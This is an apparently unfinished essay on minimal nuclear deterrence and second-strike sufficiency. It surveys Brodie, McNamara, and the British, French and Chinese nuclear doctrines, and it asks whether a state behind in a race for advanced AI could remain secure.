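# Is second place tolerable? Small nuclear arsenals and the race for advanced AI

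## Why can a state with fewer nuclear weapons be safe?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. It works when a government considering an attack expects the retaliation to do it more harm than the attack could do it good. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of warheads, while Britain, France and China each had a few hundred at most. Strategists call the smaller posture minimal deterrence, which means keeping only as many nuclear weapons as a state needs to deter an attack on itself. It rests on a claim known as nuclear sufficiency, that once a state has enough weapons to retaliate even after being attacked, having more than its rival adds little security.

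A state can be safe with fewer nuclear weapons than its rival, even though most other military strength is relative. Five hundred tanks are a strong force against a hundred and a weak one against five thousand, because tanks fight other tanks. A nuclear weapon aimed at a city has to reach the city, not defeat the enemy's nuclear weapons. The damage then depends on the city, and a rival that doubles its own arsenal does not make its cities any harder to destroy.

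### Brodie's argument about numbers

Writing at Yale about six months after Hiroshima, the strategist Bernard Brodie argued that having more atomic bombs than an enemy would matter little once both sides had enough. He made the argument in his chapters on military policy in *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946). Atomic bombs were too scarce and too powerful to use on anything but dense concentrations of enemy strength, which meant cities. The United States had 92 cities of 100,000 people or more, holding about 29 per cent of the population. Once an attacker had destroyed places of that size, each further bomb would achieve much less, so in any conflict bombs beyond a certain number would be a luxury. If 2,000 bombs were enough for either side to destroy the other's economy, a side with 6,000 would have little advantage over a side with 2,000.

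Air defences did not make the older logic hold either. Brodie imagined 3,000 bombers, each carrying one atomic bomb and flying separately, against 9,000 alerted American fighters. Although outnumbered three to one, the bombers could still plausibly destroy most of their target cities, since only one had to get through to each city. Brodie concluded that the chief purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, must from then on be to avert them. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* quotes this conclusion, his best known, as the starting point of the whole field.

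Brodie did not expect governments to stop building once they had as many weapons as were useful, because nobody could calculate that number in advance and because governments would want the political credit for being ahead. More importantly, his argument that a smaller arsenal can be enough holds only while both sides can retaliate. A state that could destroy its rival's cities without losing its own would be close to final victory.

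### Striking second

A state that owns 2,000 bombs may therefore have fewer left after an attack. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) is the classic warning that owning nuclear weapons does not guarantee this ability. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, criticized a journalist's remark that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. The remark assumed that the ten bombs would be delivered. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, the chance of any one surviving so large an attack was around one in a million.

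In this analysis, a retaliatory force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive an attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy its target despite shelters or evacuation. The attacker chooses when to strike and can target whichever of these steps looks weakest.

Having more weapons helps with some of these hurdles, but how a state bases them can help more. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, put the ten-year cost of a thousand pounds of missile payload at $4.5 million for Minuteman missiles in fixed silos and $14.2 million for Polaris missiles in submarines. Counting only payload that was reliable and would survive a heavy Soviet attack, the silo figure rose to $62 million. The submarine figure, counted the same way,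 was $31.8 million whether the attack was light or heavy. A state that cares only about striking second should often prefer a smaller force that an enemy cannot find.

### Attacking weapons and attacking cities

Counterforce means attacking an opponent's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. As in tank warfare, the forces an attacker needs depend on what the opponent has built. If the opponent adds silos, hides launchers or sends more submarines to sea, the attacker needs more warheads, better accuracy or better intelligence.

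In a survey of US counterforce capabilities, Leitenberg (2026) notes that large cities and their infrastructure cannot move, so without active defences it is fairly easy to work out how many weapons would do catastrophic damage to them. To threaten such retaliation, a state needs only that many weapons to survive an attack. The size of the rival's arsenal matters only because of the damage it can do to those weapons before they launch.

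The United States never accepted that the threshold was all that mattered. According to *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21*, McNamara rejected both minimum deterrence and a full first-strike capability in 1961. Deterrence might fail, and then the country would want to hit high-priority military targets. Planners called this aim damage limitation, and it included missile defence and civil defence as well as counterforce. It conflicts with the other side's deterrent. The Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, McNamara's memorandum to Johnson of December 1964, explained that limiting damage to the United States meant defeating the Soviet ability to retaliate, and that Soviet damage limitation likewise meant defeating the American ability to do so.

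The same memorandum explains why the retaliator usually had the advantage in this contest. If the United States tried to protect 80 per cent or more of its people, the Soviet Union could frustrate the attempt by adding missiles, which would cost substantially less than the additional American defences. A sufficient arsenal was affordable because staying above the threshold cost less than pushing a rival below it. This cost advantage depended on the technology of the 1960s and was not inevitable.

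### How much is enough?

McNamara's test for the American force was assured destruction, which *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967) defined as a highly reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor even after absorbing a surprise first strike. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, reported in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?* that this meant being able to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and 50 per cent of Soviet industry. This standard was a judgment rather than a finding about what Soviet leaders feared. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book, Enthoven and Smith wrote that the defence secretary had reached this judgment and that the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted it.

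The book's table of damage gives a reason to stop adding warheads at some point. One hundred delivered warheads of one megaton each (an explosive force equal to a million tons of TNT) would kill about 37 million people, 15 per cent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Two hundred would kill 21 per cent of the population and destroy 72 per cent of industry. Beyond that, additional warheads would add much less damage for the money. The 1964 memorandum contains an earlier version of the calculation, with lower estimates for the smallest numbers of warheads but the same pattern of diminishing returns. It assumes a Soviet population of 240 million with limited protection from fallout.

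| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 10% | 50% |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% |

The curve bends because, as Brodie argued in 1946, an attacker runs out of large targets. About 150 Soviet cities held a quarter of the population and two-thirds of industrial capacity. The Department of Defense calculated that each warhead beyond roughly 850 would fall on a town of fewer than 20,000 people. Industrial damage is nearly flat after 400 warheads. Deaths keep climbing, but far more slowly, from about 250,000 per warhead for the first hundred to about 22,500 per warhead for the last four hundred. "Levelling off" is therefore accurate for industrial damage but somewhat overstates the slowdown in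 deaths. The table does support the claim that a country that has already lost 68 million citizens and three-quarters of its industry has little left to threaten. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1959), in a hostile summary of minimum deterrence, gave its supporters' argument as "you can't blow a man's brains out twice".

Officials disagreed widely about where the threshold lay. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough?* collects their estimates, which range from 232 warheads (Admiral Arleigh Burke, 1957) through McNamara's 400 megatons to about 5,000 weapons in a later report for US Strategic Command. Fewer than 15 submarines could have carried Burke's 232 warheads, but he wanted 45, with 29 always at sea, so that enough would survive an attack.

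McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought all such figures belonged to an unreal world. In his 1969 *Foreign Affairs* essay "To Cap the Volcano", he wrote that real political leaders would see even one hydrogen bomb on one of their own cities as a catastrophic blunder, and that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history". He still held this view in 1978, when he called analysts who set acceptable levels of loss "inhuman", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Bundy Discusses Nuclear Weapons*.

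If Bundy was right, the threshold is under ten delivered warheads rather than 400, and a small arsenal has a wide margin. Bundy had observed two presidents closely, which gives his view some weight, but his experience is evidence about American presidents, not about every ruler who might consider an attack. Wohlstetter doubted the lower figure because modest civil defence might limit the damage from ten bombs to what a government could tolerate, and because Russia had survived terrible losses before.

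### A worked example

Suppose a state has 200 warheads and a much stronger enemy strikes first. The strike destroys 95 per cent of the warheads, which leaves ten. If the state launches those ten and the enemy's missile defences stop half of them, five get through.

200 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 5

In this example, the attacker's strike destroys 19 of every 20 warheads, yet five still get through in retaliation. That falls far short of McNamara's standard for deterrence, but by Bundy's it is a disaster that no sane leader would invite. The 1964 memorandum projected that the three largest American cities alone would hold 28.6 million people in 1970, nearly 14 per cent of the country.

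However, this calculation depends on someone surviving with the authority and communications to order retaliation, the order going out, the ten remaining warheads working, and each one that gets through hitting a city. It also depends on the victim being willing to retaliate after losing nearly everything it might have hoped to protect, or at least on the attacker being unable to count on restraint.

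It also hides the difference between an average and a guarantee. If each of 200 warheads independently has a 2.5 per cent chance of arriving, the probability that none arrives is 0.975 to the power of 200, or about 0.6 per cent. If the same warheads are instead split evenly among four submarines, the enemy has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each boat, and half the warheads on any surviving boat arrive, the average is still five arrivals. But the chance that all four boats sink is 0.95 to the power of four, about 81 per cent, so the attacker would probably escape unharmed. In the remaining 19 per cent of cases it would lose something like 25 cities, or more. Deterrence then depends on first-strike uncertainty, the attacker's inability to be sure that it has destroyed every weapon that could strike back. A one-in-five chance of national ruin would stop most governments in most circumstances,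 but it gives the defender much less security than near-certain retaliation.

The result is also sensitive to how well the attacker's weapons and defences work. If the first strike destroys 99 per cent of the victim's warheads instead of 95 per cent, and the defences stop 90 per cent of the remainder instead of 50 per cent, the expected number of arrivals falls from five to 0.2. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others, the chance that none arrives rises from under 1 per cent to about 82 per cent. The attacker could make these gains without adding warheads, through better sensors, better interceptors or a way into the victim's command network.

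### From warheads to AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all of them. Some who expect such systems believe that the state ahead in the race to build them (the leader) could gain a decisive strategic advantage over the state behind (the follower). A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for a state to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

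Whether a state can tolerate second place in AI depends on what a lead in AI provides. AI may be a threshold good, as warheads largely were. A follower whose AI was good enough to run its economy and defend its networks would then be secure, however far ahead the leader was. It may instead be a relative good, like tanks, so that every month of lead gives the leader more wealth or military strength at the follower's expense. Or the leader may be able to use AI to cancel the protection that the follower's nuclear arsenal already provides, by finding its submarines, stopping its missiles and disabling its command system until none of the five warheads in the example would get through. A state could tolerate being behind in the first case as long as it stayed above the minimum, but in the third its arsenal could stop protecting it even while every warhead was intact.

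## How did Britain, France and China manage without parity?

In 1985 China had perhaps 151 nuclear warheads, and Britain and France each had about twice as many. The American and Soviet arsenals were each more than fifty times the size of China's, according to the estimates Fravel and Medeiros use in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*. None of the smaller powers tried to catch up. Each had to judge how much damage would deter a superpower, then find a way to protect enough weapons to inflict it.

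### Britain and the Moscow criterion

British planners started with numbers that the country could not have afforded. In the late 1950s a military study group, JIGSAW (the Joint Interservice Group for the Study of All-out War), tried to work out what would make the Soviet Union "break down", or stop functioning as a country. Ainslie (2013), in *Unacceptable Damage*, describes the results. JIGSAW thought that breakdown would follow if an attack affected three-quarters of the urban population, which by one estimate would take 300 to 500 one-megaton warheads. Setting the bar at half the urban population reduced the number to between 100 and 200. Another estimate was 17,670. (Ainslie campaigned against nuclear weapons, but his account rests largely on Ministry of Defence files, which he quotes at length.)

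In 1959 a committee on the future of the British deterrent looked for a compromise between these calculations and the common view that no sensible Soviet government would trade Moscow for any conquest. It picked 40 cities, and attacking them would take 44 one-megaton warheads and kill about 38 million people. Its chairman, Sir Robert Scott, thought 40 excessive and arbitrary, and proposed ten. The Royal Air Force thought ten too few, the Treasury wanted a low number to save money, and ministers settled on 15.

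The standard that lasted came from the Joint Intelligence Committee, which judged in 1962 that losing 20 major cities would be an unacceptable blow to the Soviet Union, but also that losing only the five largest would put Soviet leaders at an unacceptable disadvantage against the United States. Officials came to call the five-city standard the Moscow criterion. Britain could meet it with far fewer weapons than JIGSAW had wanted, because it needed only to leave the Soviet Union too weak to compete with the United States, rather than destroy it. This argument works only for a state whose enemy also has a stronger enemy.

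At the end of 1962 Britain arranged to buy Polaris, an American missile that submarines could launch while submerged. Each British submarine carried 16 missiles with three warheads apiece, or 48 warheads. One submarine on patrol could meet the five-city standard, and two could meet the 20-city standard. The government originally planned five boats but built four, which was enough to keep one at sea while the others were in port, under repair or in training. Submarines have carried Britain's strategic deterrent since 1969 (Fenwick 2018, *(Dis)Continuous Deterrence*). From then on, Britain's deterrent depended on the 48 warheads on the boat at sea rather than the 300 or so that Britain owned, because an enemy could hope to destroy the rest at their bases.

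Soviet missile defences around Moscow put even those 48 in doubt. In response, British officials redefined the Moscow criterion in 1972. They argued that the Soviet Union had revealed what it valued most by choosing what to defend, so a force that could get through to Moscow could automatically inflict unacceptable damage. From 1976 to 1982 Britain could guarantee the required damage to Moscow only with two submarines on patrol. When only one was at sea, it planned to attack five or ten undefended cities instead. The Chiefs of Staff had recommended retargeting Polaris in 1975–6, a decision that Stoddart examines in *Maintaining the 'Moscow Criterion'*.

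The remedy was Chevaline, a secret upgrade to Polaris that cost about £1 billion. It replaced one of each missile's three warheads with decoys and other devices to confuse interceptors above the atmosphere. Each British submarine then carried 32 warheads instead of 48, but had a better chance of hitting Moscow. Britain also benefited from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which it had not signed. The treaty and its 1974 protocol limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 100 interceptors each, at a single site. Without that limit, the Soviet Union could have defended more cities, leaving Britain with fewer undefended ones to target instead of Moscow.

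### How much damage did Britain need to threaten?

By 1977 two senior ministers, Denis Healey and David Owen, doubted that the ability to hit Moscow was worth the money. Officials turned their request for a review into a study of what a successor to Polaris should be able to do. Sir Antony Duff of the Foreign Office led the work on damage, and Sir Ronald Mason, the defence ministry's chief scientist, led the work on weapons. The Duff-Mason report of 1978 proposed several alternative standards:

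- destroying command bunkers in and outside Moscow;
- breaking down four cities, including Moscow;
- breaking down ten cities other than Moscow;
- landing one warhead on each of 30 targets outside Moscow.

Duff thought any of these options would be adequate, but that threatening the bunkers would deter most reliably and a plan that spared Moscow would deter least reliably. Officials also lowered the damage required for a city to count as broken down. The standard had been half its people killed and half its buildings severely damaged, and in 1978 they reduced both figures to 40 per cent.

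Owen proposed a much lower standard of one million dead. Michael Quinlan, the defence ministry's senior policy official, replied that this was about ten times too low. Defence IQ's *Trident Strike Needed 'To Kill 10M Russians'* also quotes his doubt that Soviet leaders would expect a country to choose "incineration rather than subjugation" in order to strike so modest a blow. On this view, the less likely Britain seemed to retaliate, the larger its threat had to be. If Soviet leaders saw only a one-in-ten chance of retaliation, a threat to kill a million people would mean an expected loss of 100,000 lives, and the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million in the Second World War. Bundy would have answered that real leaders do not make such calculations about their own cities. Neither Owen nor Quinlan could show what Soviet leaders thought.

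The argument may also have had little effect on what Britain bought. The Navy had decided in 1977, before Duff's study began, that it wanted Trident, a newer American submarine missile. Quinlan later wrote that in the early years planners had mostly looked at what an existing or intended force could do and then considered whether that was enough. Ainslie thinks this was true of the later decades too. Owen, Healey and two colleagues discussed the Duff-Mason standards in December 1978 and found them too destructive. Margaret Thatcher's government chose Trident a year later, apparently without settling on a standard.

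British criteria are therefore poor evidence of what would have deterred the Soviet Union, but better evidence of how little Britain thought it needed. From 1962 on, none of the standards in these debates called for more than two submarines at sea. The 1982 plan for Trident allowed 120 warheads on each boat, but in 2010, with the Cold War long over, the government decided that 40 were enough.

### France: what is the prize worth?

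France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 and brought nuclear-armed Mirage IV bombers into service in 1964. In 1971 it added 18 missiles in silos in the south of the country and its first missile submarine, which carried 16 more. Since 1972 it has kept at least one submarine on patrol at all times. Its force could therefore survive an attack in much the same way as Britain's, but France gave a different explanation of why a small force was enough.

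The French called their doctrine *dissuasion du faible au fort*, deterrence of the strong by the weak. General Pierre Marie Gallois, one of its architects, argued that the damage France had to threaten depended on what France was worth to an attacker. Even on pessimistic assumptions, he said, the air force could wreck ten cities in Russia, and "France is not a prize worthy of ten Russian cities". In symbols, an attack does not pay if

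p × D > V

where V is what the attacker would gain by defeating France, D is the damage that French retaliation would do, and p is the probability, in the attacker's eyes, that France would retaliate and its weapons would get through. Suppose that Soviet leaders would have given up two cities, but no more, to defeat France. A threat to ten cities would then deter them as long as they put the chance of retaliation above one in five. The United States was a bigger prize, so by the same reasoning it would have needed to threaten more.

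Charles de Gaulle, president from 1959 to 1969, made a similar argument more graphically. In a remark often attributed to him, he predicted that within ten years France would be able to kill 80 million Russians. He said nobody would lightly attack a country with that power, even if they could kill 800 million French people, supposing there were that many. Eighty million was about a third of the Soviet population, more than McNamara required the whole American force to be able to kill. Destroying Gallois's ten cities would have fallen well short of McNamara's standard. If Gallois was right about how much France was worth to an attacker, de Gaulle's figure was far more than France needed.

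The formula depends on inputs that are hard to estimate. The Soviet Union was unlikely to attack France alone, but it might have done so as part of a war for all of western Europe, which would have made V much larger. The probability of retaliation is also uncertain, because a French president who ordered a strike on Soviet cities would be inviting the destruction of France. General Lucien Poirier, who developed French doctrine at the defence ministry in the 1960s and early 1970s, dealt with this partly by limiting the weapons' purpose to protecting France's vital interests, above all its survival as a nation, because a threat of nuclear retaliation was most believable there. An attacker would then be weighing a limited gain against a risk that it could not rule out.

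Poirier and his colleagues also wanted a step between surrender and attacking cities. From 1974 France had short-range Pluton missiles, which it planned to fire at an advancing army as a final warning. This made some sense as a way to raise p, since a president who had used nuclear weapons once would look more likely to use them again. But a Pluton launched from French soil could reach only as far as West Germany, an ally.

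After the Cold War, French governments described their aim as "strict sufficiency", which meant keeping the arsenal at the minimum that deterrence required. They scrapped the silo missiles and the short-range land missiles. In 2008 President Nicolas Sarkozy announced a 30 per cent cut in the air force's nuclear weapons, which would leave France with about 290 warheads in all. Presidents also began to talk about striking an aggressor's centres of power instead of killing tens of millions of people. France kept up its submarine patrols throughout, but it did not try to size its force against Russia's, which still had several thousand warheads.

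### China's small and vulnerable force

China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964. For about two decades afterwards, its force would have failed most of Wohlstetter's tests for the ability to retaliate. Fravel and Medeiros put it at about 75 warheads after ten years. Most of the missiles sat in caves, and crews had to roll them out, stand them upright and fill them with liquid fuel before launch. The bombers could reach only the Russian Far East or Japan. China launched one missile submarine in the 1980s, but it made no patrols before its refit in the mid-1990s. China had no system to warn of incoming missiles, and a first strike could have disabled the radio links that carried orders. It had no missile able to reach Moscow or Washington until the DF-5 of the early 1980s, and by the early 1990s it reportedly had just four, all in fixed silos.

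Chinese leaders seem to have been fairly relaxed about lacking parity. On the day of their first test they promised never to use nuclear weapons first, which left retaliation as the only use. A few months later Mao Zedong told the American journalist Edgar Snow that China did not want many bombs and that a few would be fine. In 1967 he reportedly told the French writer André Malraux that once he had six, nobody could bomb his cities. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping told Chile's foreign minister that China would stop developing the weapons once it had the power to counterattack. In 1983 he told Canada's prime minister that if the superpowers wanted to destroy China, "they themselves will also suffer some retaliation". Fravel and Medeiros found nothing in their sources like the British arguments about five cities or ten, and no Chinese document that explains how much retaliation would be enough or how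 many weapons had to survive to deliver it.

China's arsenal probably stayed small more because of its leaders' beliefs than because of political disorder. In *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (2007), the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis argued that Chinese leaders believed deterrence was easy to achieve and did not depend much on the size or readiness of their forces. Fravel and Medeiros object that he inferred this belief from the forces themselves. A country can have a small arsenal without wanting one, so they looked at what the leaders had said, and came to a similar view. They also found that disorder played a part. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's political upheaval of 1966–76, paralysed the army's research institutes, and the missile force did not systematically study how to use its weapons until the mid-1980s. Yet China had enough nuclear material to build a larger arsenal than it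 did, and when the disorder ended, it put more effort into making its weapons survivable than into building more of them.

Fravel and Medeiros call this strategy assured retaliation, which means threatening unacceptable damage with a small number of survivable weapons. They think the term fits China better than minimal deterrence does. It may well describe what China's leaders wanted, but it overstates what they had.

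### How uncertain is uncertain enough?

Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, argues that China relied on first-strike uncertainty, which he treats as the probability that an attacker will suffer retaliation. Retaliation is assured only if some weapons would survive a surprise attack in peacetime and still launch. Wu gives four ways to achieve this: a very large arsenal, a quiet submarine always at sea, silo missiles ready to launch on warning, or mobile missiles that keep moving at random. Britain and France had such a submarine, while China had none of the four.

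China kept the number and location of its missiles secret, camouflaged silos, and put some launchers where mountains would obstruct a direct hit. In a crisis, crews would drive the mobile missiles out of their tunnels to concealed sites. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually exchanged the coordinates of their silos to reassure each other, but the same openness would have weakened China's deterrent. China also stored most of its warheads away from the missiles in peacetime, which reduced the risk of an accidental launch but made a surprise attack more dangerous. Wu concludes that Chinese leaders considered a possible retaliation good enough, because they could have put the force on alert and chose not to.

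Some uncertainty is always present, so Wu asks how much is needed for deterrence. He looks for the point at which each government began to believe that China could retaliate.

| Period | China's main nuclear forces | American and Soviet view: could China retaliate? | Chinese leaders' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1960s to early 1970s | A few bombers and medium-range DF-2 missiles | No | No |
| Mid-1970s | About 25 mobile DF-3 missiles | Yes | No |
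| Late 1970s to early 1980s | More DF-3s, first DF-5s | Probably yes | No |
| From about 1984 | About 110 DF-3s, eight DF-4s and two DF-5s | Probably yes | Yes |

In 1971 Henry Kissinger, the US national security adviser, said that the United States could not disarm the Soviet Union but had some ability to disarm China. Three years later, a US intelligence estimate credited China with "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability against the USSR". China had gained this capability with the DF-3, a mobile missile with a range of 2,650 kilometres. The missile was cumbersome and needed a convoy of service trucks and at least four hours of preparation before launch. Wu finds the threshold for credible retaliation surprisingly low.

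Chinese leaders took about ten years longer to be convinced, because they knew more about the missile force's problems. Until the late 1970s its units could not launch a missile without help from industry or the test ranges. Until about 1980 they could not operate missiles for half of each year, after the experienced soldiers had left and before the recruits had learned the job. Foreign intelligence agencies could see that China had deployed a missile much more easily than they could find out whether its crew knew how to fire it, so they assumed that it did, which gave China a stronger deterrent than its forces' actual abilities justified.

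The evidence for the American side of this history comes from declassified estimates. The Soviet side is less well documented, because Wu has no internal Soviet documents from the mid-1970s and relies on a Russian military academic who wrote in 1994. Showing that a government believed China could retaliate also does not show that it wanted to attack and held back. China's DF-3 missile could threaten American bases in Asia, but not American cities.

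Even so, 25 mediocre missiles could worry an attacker. If an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each missile, and each outcome was independent, its chance of destroying all 25 would be 0.9 to the power of 25, or about 7 per cent. For an even chance of destroying them all, it would need a success rate of more than 97 per cent against each one. Against the four DF-5s of the early 1990s, an attacker with a 90 per cent success rate would destroy them all about two times in three. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what either superpower could do, and missiles that share a tunnel may be lost together, which would improve the attacker's odds.

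Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled the problem more carefully with a simplified nuclear exchange. He tested China's forces against a Soviet attack in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found that Chinese retaliation was far from assured in all three cases. Yet in 1984 the missile force formally entered combat duty and, by Wu's earlier account, its leaders became confident that they could retaliate. Their confidence therefore did not come from a secure second-strike capability. Wu concludes that China's criterion for effective deterrence was very low.

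American strategists were less convinced that China had done enough. In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States could destroy China's force in a first strike. Wu thinks they unreasonably assume perfect intelligence, and points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which coalition aircraft flew 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles without a confirmed kill of a mobile launcher. He admits that the comparison overstates how well China's missiles would survive, since the United States has watched them far more closely than it watched Iraq's.

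By 2019 China's position was better. Since 2007 it had fielded mobile, solid-fuelled missiles that could reach the United States. Defense Priorities' *Why a Taiwan conflict could go nuclear* (2024) cites a Pentagon estimate that put China's operational stockpile in the low 200s, roughly level with Britain's, while the United States had about 3,800 warheads. Talmadge (2019), in *China and Nuclear Weapons*, judged that China was mainly trying to make its small arsenal more survivable and had not abandoned no first use. Washington had long resisted acknowledging that the two countries were vulnerable to each other. Glaser and Fetter (2016), who examined whether the United States should keep trying to limit the damage China could do to it, noted that American officials would not say whether they accepted this vulnerability, and that Chinese experts took the silence as a bad sign. The Belfer Center's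 *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation* reported similar worries among Chinese analysts about new American capabilities. It expected China to respond with only a modest expansion, but the arsenal has recently grown by more than that.

### A modest aim and an uncertain rival

Avery Goldstein's *Deterrence and Security in the 21st Century* (2000) is the best-known comparison of these three countries. Goldstein argued that even a force as weak as China's could deter, because enemy leaders could not be sure of escaping retaliation. Wu thinks this is too optimistic, since their doubt could be too small to matter. Wu's history gives this view some support. China already had a few bombers and missiles in 1969, when Soviet leaders considered a nuclear strike during a border conflict, but neither government thought these gave China the ability to retaliate. China gained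 that ability only once it could move and hide its weapons.

All three countries came to rely on forces that an enemy would struggle to find, though they accepted very different levels of risk. Britain and France paid for enough submarines to keep one at sea at all times. China went for decades without any comparable guarantee. Its experience suggests that Britain may have bought more certainty than it needed, or that China was lucky. Jeffrey Lewis raised a related doubt in a foreword to Fenwick's study, writing that if the British government could tolerate a break in its patrols, it had many more options for defending the country than it admitted.

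A small force was enough for Britain, France and China because they wanted it to deter attacks on their own countries. None of them planned to win a nuclear war or to protect its own cities during one, and Britain and France were also allied with the United States. An attacker would have had to destroy the whole force to be sure of escaping retaliation. Even if Soviet planners could find 24 of 25 Chinese missiles, or three of four British submarines, they could not promise their leaders that every Soviet city would survive.

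## Was second place really tolerable in the nuclear age?

No country has tried to conquer Britain, France or China since they acquired nuclear weapons. This fits the claim that a small arsenal is enough, but other things may have kept them safe. The superpowers also acted as though they needed more than a small arsenal that could survive a first strike. In *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11*, Talmadge, Narang and colleagues discuss the challenge this behavior poses to the theory of the nuclear revolution. The theory's best-known defenders, Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser, argued that once two nuclear states are vulnerable to each other's retaliation, neither can gain much by competing for a better arsenal.

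### Why did the superpowers keep competing?

If they were right, the Cold War arms race is hard to explain. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". By September 1961, analysts using new satellite photographs had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States kept building, and by 1967 it had 1,054 intercontinental missiles and 41 missile submarines. McNamara conceded that year that this was more than the country needed. He explained that in 1961 the government was guarding against a Soviet build-up that was possible but not certain.

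The original scare is compatible with sufficiency, because American bombers on a few crowded airfields might not have survived a large missile attack. Later developments are harder to reconcile with sufficiency, because neither side needed them to destroy cities. Both superpowers developed missiles that carried several warheads and were accurate enough to destroy silos, and the US Navy learned to follow Soviet missile submarines.

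*The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, asks why intense competition persists if nuclear weapons deter so well, as Vieluf (2021) put it in a review. They argue that a secure second-strike capability is harder to get, and easier to lose, than the theory assumes. A government cannot be sure how much retaliation its rival would fear, so it has a reason to build more than the minimum. Better sensors and more accurate missiles can make a survivable force vulnerable again. A state losing a conventional war may also use a few nuclear weapons to stop it, which gives its opponent a reason to want the ability to destroy the rest.

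Brendan Green argued in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) that American officials in the 1970s did not trust mutual vulnerability to last. They steered the competition towards the quality of weapons, where the United States had a technical lead, even as they signed treaties limiting numbers. Mahnken wrote in *Book Review Roundtable* that the book exposes a gap between Cold War theory and practice. Green and Austin Long concluded that the American hunt for Soviet submarines and mobile missiles had gone much better than outsiders knew, and that Soviet officials worried about whether they could still retaliate.

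The Soviet Union moved its submarines into defended waters near its own coast and built a backup system for sending launch orders if its leaders were dead. It had tens of thousands of warheads at the time, whereas about 120 missiles had been enough to make Chinese leaders confident. One likely reason for the difference is that the United States was trying much harder to find Soviet weapons than Chinese ones.

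Jervis had answered this kind of evidence long before these books appeared. He never claimed that governments behaved as the theory recommended, and *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) complained at length that they did not. He thought no strategy could abolish mutual vulnerability, so trying to escape it cost a great deal and changed little. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) he set out what should happen if he was right. The superpowers would stay at peace, crises would be rare, the status quo would be fairly easy to preserve, and political outcomes would depend little on who had more weapons. The superpowers did stay at peace, and serious crises between them became less frequent after 1962.

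But if every bid for superiority counts as a mistake, no amount of competition can count against the theory. The peace might even have depended on some of that competition. Soviet submarines remained a credible threat partly because the Soviet Navy spent heavily on protecting them, and Britain paid for Chevaline to keep its own deterrent credible.

In *Just Like Yesterday*, Avey (2023) reviewed the critics' arguments and found them compatible with restraint. The critics accept that a war between vulnerable states could escalate by accident, which discourages such states from starting one. Avey also noted that the pressure to compete is much weaker for some nuclear states than for others. Britain, France and China probably faced less of it because the superpowers aimed most of their counterforce effort at each other. But equipment built to hunt Soviet submarines can also be used against Chinese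 ones, so a small power could lose this advantage quickly if a superpower came to see it as the main enemy.

### Do larger arsenals win crises?

Political scientists have tried to test Jervis's last prediction by looking at who gets their way in disputes. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argued that superiority helps even when both sides can retaliate. He treats a crisis as a contest in risk-taking, in which the danger of war rises until one side gives way. In a simplified version of the argument, a state stands firm as long as

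r × C < V

where r is the risk of nuclear war, C is what the state expects to lose in one, and V is what it would gain by winning the crisis. This is Gallois's inequality seen from the attacker's side. Suppose that both states think the prize is worth two cities. If the stronger state expects to lose 20 cities in a war, it will accept a risk of up to 10 per cent. If the weaker state expects to lose 40, it will accept only 5 per cent, so it should back down first. The argument needs leaders who see a real difference between losing 20 cities and losing 40. Bundy thought that they did not.

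In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) argued that nuclear weapons should be poor tools of coercion because a state cannot use them to seize disputed territory or whatever else is at stake, and because carrying out a nuclear threat would do the state far more harm than most disputes justify. They and Kroenig published opposing articles, based on different data, in the same issue of *International Organization*.

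| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, split into 52 observations | More than 200 explicit threats, by states with and without nuclear weapons |
| Dataset | International Crisis Behavior | Militarized Compellent Threats |
| What counts as success | The state achieves its goals in the crisis | The target gives in to the demand |
| Main result | The state with more warheads is more likely to win | Nuclear-armed states are no more likely to succeed |

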